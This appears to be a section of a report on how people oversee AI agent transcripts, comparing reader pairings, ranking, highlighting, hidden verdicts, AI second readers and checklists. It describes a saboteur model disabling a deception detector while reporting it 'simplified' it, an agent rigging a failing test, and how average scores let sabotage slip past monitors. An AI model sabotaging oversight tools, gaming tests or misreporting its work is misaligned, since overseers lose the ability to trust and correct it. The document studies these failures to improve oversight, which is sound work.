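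The rule for settling disagreements matters as much as the number of readers. If three independent readers each catch 60% of faults and two must agree, they catch only 65% together, compared with 84% when a flag from either of two readers is enough. However, requiring agreement cuts false alarms to under 1%. A third reader who can see what the first one flagged should do better than this calculation suggests, but a majority rule will always be most likely to reject unusual faults that only one person noticed.

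### Pairing a specialist with an outsider

If people who trained together miss the same faults, a company might do better to pair a specialist with someone from another field. The table gives estimates, based on earlier experiments, of how often both members of a pair would miss a fault, assuming their misses are independent.

| What they had to notice | Two specialists both miss | Specialist and less skilled partner both miss |
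|---|---|---|
| Large gorilla in a fingerprint | 81% | 50% |
| Patient's head moving during an operation | 34% | 10% |
| Small gorilla in a fingerprint | 49% | 56% |
| Silent defect in an agent's code | 18% | 36% |

A specialist paired with a novice does much better than two specialists when specialists have learned to ignore the thing that matters, and much worse when noticing it takes skill. The figures probably overstate how well two specialists do, because they are the pair most likely to miss the same things. Still, a beginner is a poor replacement for a second programmer when the main worry is a query that drops shops. Experts are also no worse than novices, on average, at noticing unexpected things, so a lack of expertise is not enough reason to choose someone as a checker.

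The case is stronger for an outsider who knows something the specialist doesn't. For the sales-report run, that could be the sales manager who asked for the faster report. The manager couldn't judge the new query, but would know that nobody had asked for short file names and would want to check that the figures still matched. The medical students who noticed the patient's head moving were also capable outsiders of this kind, since they knew what an operation should look like but had not spent years watching monitors.

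Research on AI text partly supports mixing readers. In Russell and colleagues' study, a new model fooled one of the frequent chatbot users, but the others still did well because they relied on different signs. In Levy and colleagues' study, however, readers tended to give the same wrong answers even though they had studied different subjects. An outsider therefore has to bring different knowledge or reading habits, and a different degree may not be enough.

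Members of a mixed pair should read separately and write down their concerns before they talk, since a manager who hears that the programmer is satisfied may drop a good question. If only the manager raises a concern, the pair should check it against the log rather than ask a second programmer, who would find it as unimportant as the first did.

Nobody appears to have tested mixed pairs on agent transcripts. A fair trial would compare a pair made up of a programmer and a sales manager with a pair of programmers, and also with one programmer who has as much reading time as a pair has in total. Without the lone programmer, any benefit of adding a second person could come from the extra reading time.

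## Tools that direct a skilled reader's attention

Most companies cannot pay a second overseer to read every transcript, so they also use software to direct the first one's attention. Ranking puts the transcripts most likely to be faulty at the top of a list. Highlighting marks passages that deserve a look, and summaries shorten the record. Some tools also give a verdict, which a company can show to the overseer or hide. All of these save time, but the overseer is less likely to see anything the software passes over.

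### One researcher, five models and 2,100 transcripts

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's usual audit of a new model would expose a model that was trying to harm the company. They audited five models, three of which sabotaged Anthropic's work. An automated auditor, an AI agent that puts other models into test situations and scores what they do, produced about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

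Bowman classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur at least a 97% chance of being one and the other two less than 50%. Two hours for 2,100 transcripts is about three and a half seconds each, so Bowman can have read only a small part of them. In one of the incriminating transcripts, a user asked the model to repair a program that checks AI outputs for signs of deception, because the program kept running out of memory. The model emptied the program's lists of suspicious phrases, which left the program unable to detect deception, and reported that it had "simplified" the detector.

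The automated auditor on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always scored and described the individual transcripts correctly, but it lost the evidence when it combined them. Its overall reports missed the other two saboteurs, whose average scores were no worse than those of the harmless models.

An average score can hide a few blatant cases. Suppose the auditor scores 400 transcripts of one model from 1 to 10, giving a 10 to eight that show open sabotage and a 3 to the rest. Those eight raise the average by only 0.14 (8 × 7 ÷ 400), and harmless models could easily differ by more than that. Sorting the transcripts from highest to lowest score would put those eight at the top of the list.

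Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. One useful score measured "bizarre" behaviour that nothing in the conversation had prompted. It may have helped because nobody has to name the type of misconduct in advance to use it.

Ranking should reduce the prevalence effect, because a reader who starts at the top of the list finds faults often. It doesn't help readers find faults that get low scores. These probably include missing steps, because AI checkers are poor at noticing omissions. A company could add some randomly chosen transcripts to each reader's list, which would at least show how much the ranking misses.

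The audit is weak evidence about expertise. It had one reader, who knew this kind of audit well, and no novice for comparison. Perhaps anyone who read the top 20 transcripts would have reached the same answers. The saboteurs were also easy to catch in some ways, since nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing and they misbehaved even in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic.

The test was unusually hard in another way, because the two harmless models behaved worse than the models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with a released model. They also point out that some sabotage would look like honest mistakes in any single transcript. An auditor would need averages across many transcripts to catch a model that just does slightly worse work than it could.

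Someone also has to decide what to score. In *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, the UK's AI Security Institute recommends reading at least a few transcripts by hand before designing an automated scanner, then checking the scanner's results against human labels. Without that first reading, a scanner will probably check only for faults its designers already had in mind.

### Marked passages and green ticks

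Software can mark the important parts of a single transcript or replace it with something shorter. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested several ways of doing this with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company who had some familiarity with agents.

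In the first study, people had the usual full record of steps, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 people got a wrong answer. The most common error, which affected six people, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six noticed.

The second study compared three shorter displays. People saw an answer the agent had already produced and judged whether it was right.

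| Display | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| List of requirements and of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. But the flowchart may also have done badly because it shows the agent's process while hiding how the agent carried out each step. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A programmer who recognises a standard fix for a slow script could make the same mistake.

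For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements to the full record, with highlighted passages and links between the two. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new people judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong.

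| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Accuracy rose slightly, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the old display to 37 with the new one. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people had rejected with the old display. So the new display made people more confident in their misses without reducing how many they made. With only 12 people, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the confidence interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes zero.

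The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. A display made this way for the sales-report transcript would put a tick beside "all tests pass".

The question marks are more promising because they show what is missing. One participant in the second study preferred the list of requirements because it showed what the agent had been unable to find. A line reading "figures unchanged: unknown" would point an overseer to the missing comparison. But whoever writes the list has to think of that requirement, and the display must not mark it as met just because the agent reported nothing about it.

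Highlighting can also help readers trace an argument through long reasoning text. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, who complained that the text was too long and that they couldn't connect conclusions to premises. The researchers then built a tool that marks suspect steps and draws lines from each step to those it depends on. It searches the web to check facts and uses a program to test whether conclusions follow from their premises.

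The researchers evaluated the tool by interviewing the 16 people who tried it. Participants found it helpful, but the Magentic-UI results show that people can feel more certain without catching more errors. A language model also draws the lines by reading the text, so the lines may show how the argument reads. In Levy and colleagues' study, the way the text read misled readers about how the reasoning had come about.

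Marks on a page should help most with the kinds of faults the software is designed to detect. They could make an unexpected oddity harder to notice, because an unmarked line looks already checked. The mention of a second reviewer at step 9 contains no false fact or broken inference, so an error detector would be unlikely to mark it, and a summary would probably leave it out.

### Hiding the machine's verdict

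A tool's verdict can help an overseer who would otherwise miss a fault, but it can also mislead one who would have judged correctly. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a form of help that avoids misleading people in this way. They recruited people online to check whether sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, and individual people about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time.

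The researchers showed people different amounts of the AI's work on those 280 sentences. People who saw its verdict, explanation and confidence relied on the AI too much. Showing only the search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Using the AI's rating where it was confident and people's ratings elsewhere gave 89.3% accuracy overall, or 91.3% when people had the search results and quotations.

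Once people had gained practice, evidence alone no longer improved their ratings, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made their ratings worse. The participants were online workers, not specialists, but the result suggests that a tool's opinion helps skilled readers less and can still make their judgements worse.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it had answered incorrectly. This difference did not appear when people instead worked on smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

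Experts can still miss errors when asked to check the verdict itself. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts saw an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

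Hiding an AI's verdict also deprives readers of useful advice when the AI is better at the task than they are. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), the AI outperformed unassisted people on every legal requirement they had to check. People who saw its recommendations caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its incorrect advice. A company can keep much of that benefit by showing overseers the verdict after they record their own judgement.

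Labels on a transcript are also judgments, even when they look like descriptions. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) tested automatic labels on records of agents using a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. The rule for "verified" counted any repeated calculation as a check, so an agent stuck in a loop was labeled as having verified its work. One of the researchers agreed with this label in 67 of 81 cases, but most runs contained no verification, so much of that agreement could have been chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.29.

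That researcher could see the labels while reviewing 90 records, and accepted every label in one step for 67 of them. All the evidence in this review that the label "correct" was reliable came from those 67 records, so it shows little about what an independent reader would have decided. Adeniji and colleagues then gave 40 records to two people who couldn't see the labels. These readers confirmed the label "correct" every time, but they agreed with each other about verification no better than the researcher had agreed with the software (again 0.29). Hiding labels makes readers more independent, but it doesn't help them apply a label that has no clear meaning.

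Hiding a monitor's verdict should reduce automation bias, but only if the overseer can't guess it. An overseer who is given only flagged transcripts already knows the verdict on each one. Mixing in unflagged transcripts would remove that hint.

### An AI second reader with too narrow a question

A company might use a second AI to catch what its first monitor missed. Shin tested how much an AI reader leaves out when its instructions are narrow. Each of 64 written scan descriptions mentioned a small growth in the lung and a life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Shin gave four models the same descriptions with different instructions.

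When Shin asked for all significant findings, the models reported the dangerous one nearly 100% of the time. When asked for a detailed assessment of the growth, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. None of the models mentioned it when told to report only the growth.

Shin also tried three larger models on 24 of the descriptions. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding in its usable answers to the two narrow requests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 83–96% of cases, even though one of the instructions forbade this. None of these are the newest models, so the percentages may not hold for the monitors companies use now. The wide gap between models tested in the same month is a good reason to test each monitor separately.

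In a small test, GPT-4o mini left the dangerous finding out of all 24 of its reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each report with the original description and an open request to list any critical findings the report had omitted, and it caught all 24. The same model had left out about half the dangerous findings when given the narrow task, so the question seems to have mattered more than the model's ability.

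On 24 descriptions with no hidden danger, this critic raised three false alerts (12%). At that rate, a team that reads 50 transcripts a week, nearly all of which are sound, would get about six false alerts. Over 100,000 transcripts, the critic would raise about 12,000, far too many for people to check. An open-ended critic therefore makes most sense after a ranking has shortened the list.

The test was also easier than reading a transcript, because the descriptions were short and stated the danger in medical terms that a model could hardly miss. The second reviewer at step 9 is much less obvious.

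Some researchers already combine narrow and broad questions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* used a separate AI judge for each specific misbehaviour, such as using a colleague's password, and a general judge that scored how far an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The general judge covers more, but still only one class of fault, so a skipped comparison would fall outside its scope.

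What an AI reader is told about the work's reliability can also affect how carefully it checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a model reviewed documents drafted by another AI, 30% of which contained errors. When the researchers told it that only 3% did, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the documents. When they told it the true rate, it looked something up in every review and missed no wrong figures. The study used only one model, and its instructions included the costs of checking. Still, a company has little to gain by telling an AI second reader that the agent is usually reliable, or that another monitor has already approved the run.

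### Checklists and "is anything here odd?"

People also need to know what to look for, and a checklist is the obvious way to tell them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 developers review code with two security flaws. One flaw exposed sensitive information in an error message, and the other was a password protection method that attackers can break. Some developers got no special instructions. The others were told to look for security problems, some without a checklist, some with a general one, and some with a short one written for this code and its flaws.

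| Instructions | Found the exposed information | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 | 7 of 33 |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 | 25 of 41 |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 | 20 of 35 |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 19 of 41 | 28 of 41 |

Asking developers to look for security problems made them much more likely to find the planted flaws, and neither checklist clearly helped further. Many of those who missed the password flaw said they hadn't known the method was weak, and a checklist can't help someone who doesn't recognise the flaw when they see it. One developer who found the exposed information without prompting worked at a bank that sent staff warnings about this kind of flaw. The counts cover only the two planted flaws, so they don't show whether looking for security problems made developers miss other bugs.

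Checklists have worked better in medicine, at least for some readers. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, eight physicists checking automatically generated radiotherapy plans found 27 of 40 planted errors without a checklist and 35 of 40 with one. They all used the checklist in the second half of the study, so practice may account for part of the gain. In *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, Kok, Abed and Robben (2017) found that students with a checklist detected 50.1% of the abnormalities in X-rays that had several, compared with 41.9% for students without one. The checklist made no clear difference on X-rays with one abnormality or none.

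Seven of the 20 students who used that checklist thought it was incomplete and could mislead them. For example, a reader who sees the item "rib fractures" may forget about other diseases of the ribs, or about fractures in other bones.

An imposed checklist may hinder more experienced readers. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, compared 20 observers using a checklist with an earlier group who had described their own search aloud while reading the same X-rays. Accuracy, measured as the chance of rating an abnormal image as more suspicious than a normal one, was 0.68 with the checklist and 0.75 with the spoken description. The researchers suggest that readers who describe their search can keep their own order instead of following one imposed by a checklist.

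The observers also had to look away from the image to use the list. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016) avoided that problem by having 20 radiologists follow a spoken checklist. An added nodule still made them more reluctant to report other abnormalities. A checklist may show a reader where to look next, but this one didn't change how much evidence the radiologists wanted after finding a first abnormality.

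The alternative is to ask an open question, such as "is anything here odd?" Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe (2020) tested something close to this in *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*. People with no special training searched pictures for three specific objects, such as a particular mug, and for anything from three broad categories, such as animals. In the ordinary version of the task, they missed about 30% of the items from the categories. Regular reminders of the categories didn't help.

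The researchers then split the task into two questions, first about the specific objects and then about the categories. People still missed 35% of the category items. They spent a little more than two seconds on the first question and about one on the second, so most had nearly finished looking by the time they reached the second question. An overseer who reaches "anything else?" at the bottom of a form will probably have nearly finished looking too.

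Only a full checklist helped. People who had to answer yes or no for each of the six targets missed about 18% of the category items, but they took about 8.5 seconds per picture. Nartker and colleagues suggest asking the broad question first, like the doctors who look at a scan before reading the referral, but they did not test this.

An open question helped Shin's models much more than a second question helped people. The models could evidently process the dangerous finding but left it out because nobody had asked for it. People more often fail to notice a finding at all, so a question helps them only if it makes them look again. A checklist makes them look again, but only for the findings it lists.

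### A review of the sales-report transcript

An overseer could combine these tools in a way that limits the damage each does. The procedure below assumes that a ranking has already selected the sales-report transcript. The review stages are lettered to distinguish them from the numbered steps of the agent's run.

| Stage | What the overseer does | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads only the request, and writes down what the record must show | indirect: AI checkers did better after listing the facts they expected, and the list of requirements did best in one small study |
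| B | Reads the whole transcript without a verdict or a named suspicion, and notes anything odd | for hiding the verdict, experiments on fact-checking; for the open first reading, only some doctors' habits |
| C | Writes down each fault on finding it, then rereads the request before going on | laboratory searches in which the first target disappeared; nothing with text |
| D | Answers yes or no to each item on a short checklist | trials in medicine and code review, with mixed results |
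| E | Checks each suspicion in the log or by running the script | strong: the result does not depend on the reader's intuition |
| F | Opens the monitor's verdict and an open-ended AI critic's list of omissions | one test of a critic on 24 short descriptions, with no human reader |

At stage A, the overseer writes "runs faster" and "same figures as before". A programmer would know to add "for every shop". Domain knowledge contributes most at this stage, and the overseer has to apply it before reading the agent's tidy account, which makes the work seem complete.

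At stage B, the overseer reads all 12 steps and writes a question mark beside anything that the request and the earlier steps don't explain. The overseer marks the typed-in date at step 8 and, with luck, the second reviewer at step 9. The monitor has probably flagged the rigged test, and an overseer who knew that would have less reason to read beyond it.

Stage C applies as soon as the overseer reaches step 8. They note "test no longer checks the heading" and go back to the request, which reminds them of "same figures". By the end of the run, they have found lines for the faster time at steps 3 and 6, but none for the figures.

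The checklist at stage D should be short, and an experienced overseer should be free to use it in any order. Three questions would cover this run: did the agent change a test after the test failed, does every instruction the agent mentions appear in the record, and does the log support each claim in the agent's closing report? The second question gives the overseer another chance to catch the second reviewer, but the checklist can't replace stage B.

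At stage E, the overseer searches the record for "second reviewer". If the phrase is in a file the agent opened, they read that file for other instructions. If the phrase appears nowhere else, they report that its source is unknown and don't guess at the agent's reasons. They also run the old and new scripts on the same data and compare the reports shop by shop. This will show whether the new query drops shops with no sales, provided the data includes such a shop.

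Stage F comes last so that the monitor and the critic can add to the overseer's findings without shaping them. If the critic's output repeats something the overseer already found, such as that nobody compared the figures, the overseer loses only a minute. The overseer takes anything new back to stage E, because about one in eight sound cases produced a false alert in Shin's test.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and it would take far longer than the skimming that developers described in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study. An overseer with only ten minutes should probably keep stages A and E. Together they would reveal the missing comparison and any shops that had disappeared, even if the overseer failed to notice the second reviewer.
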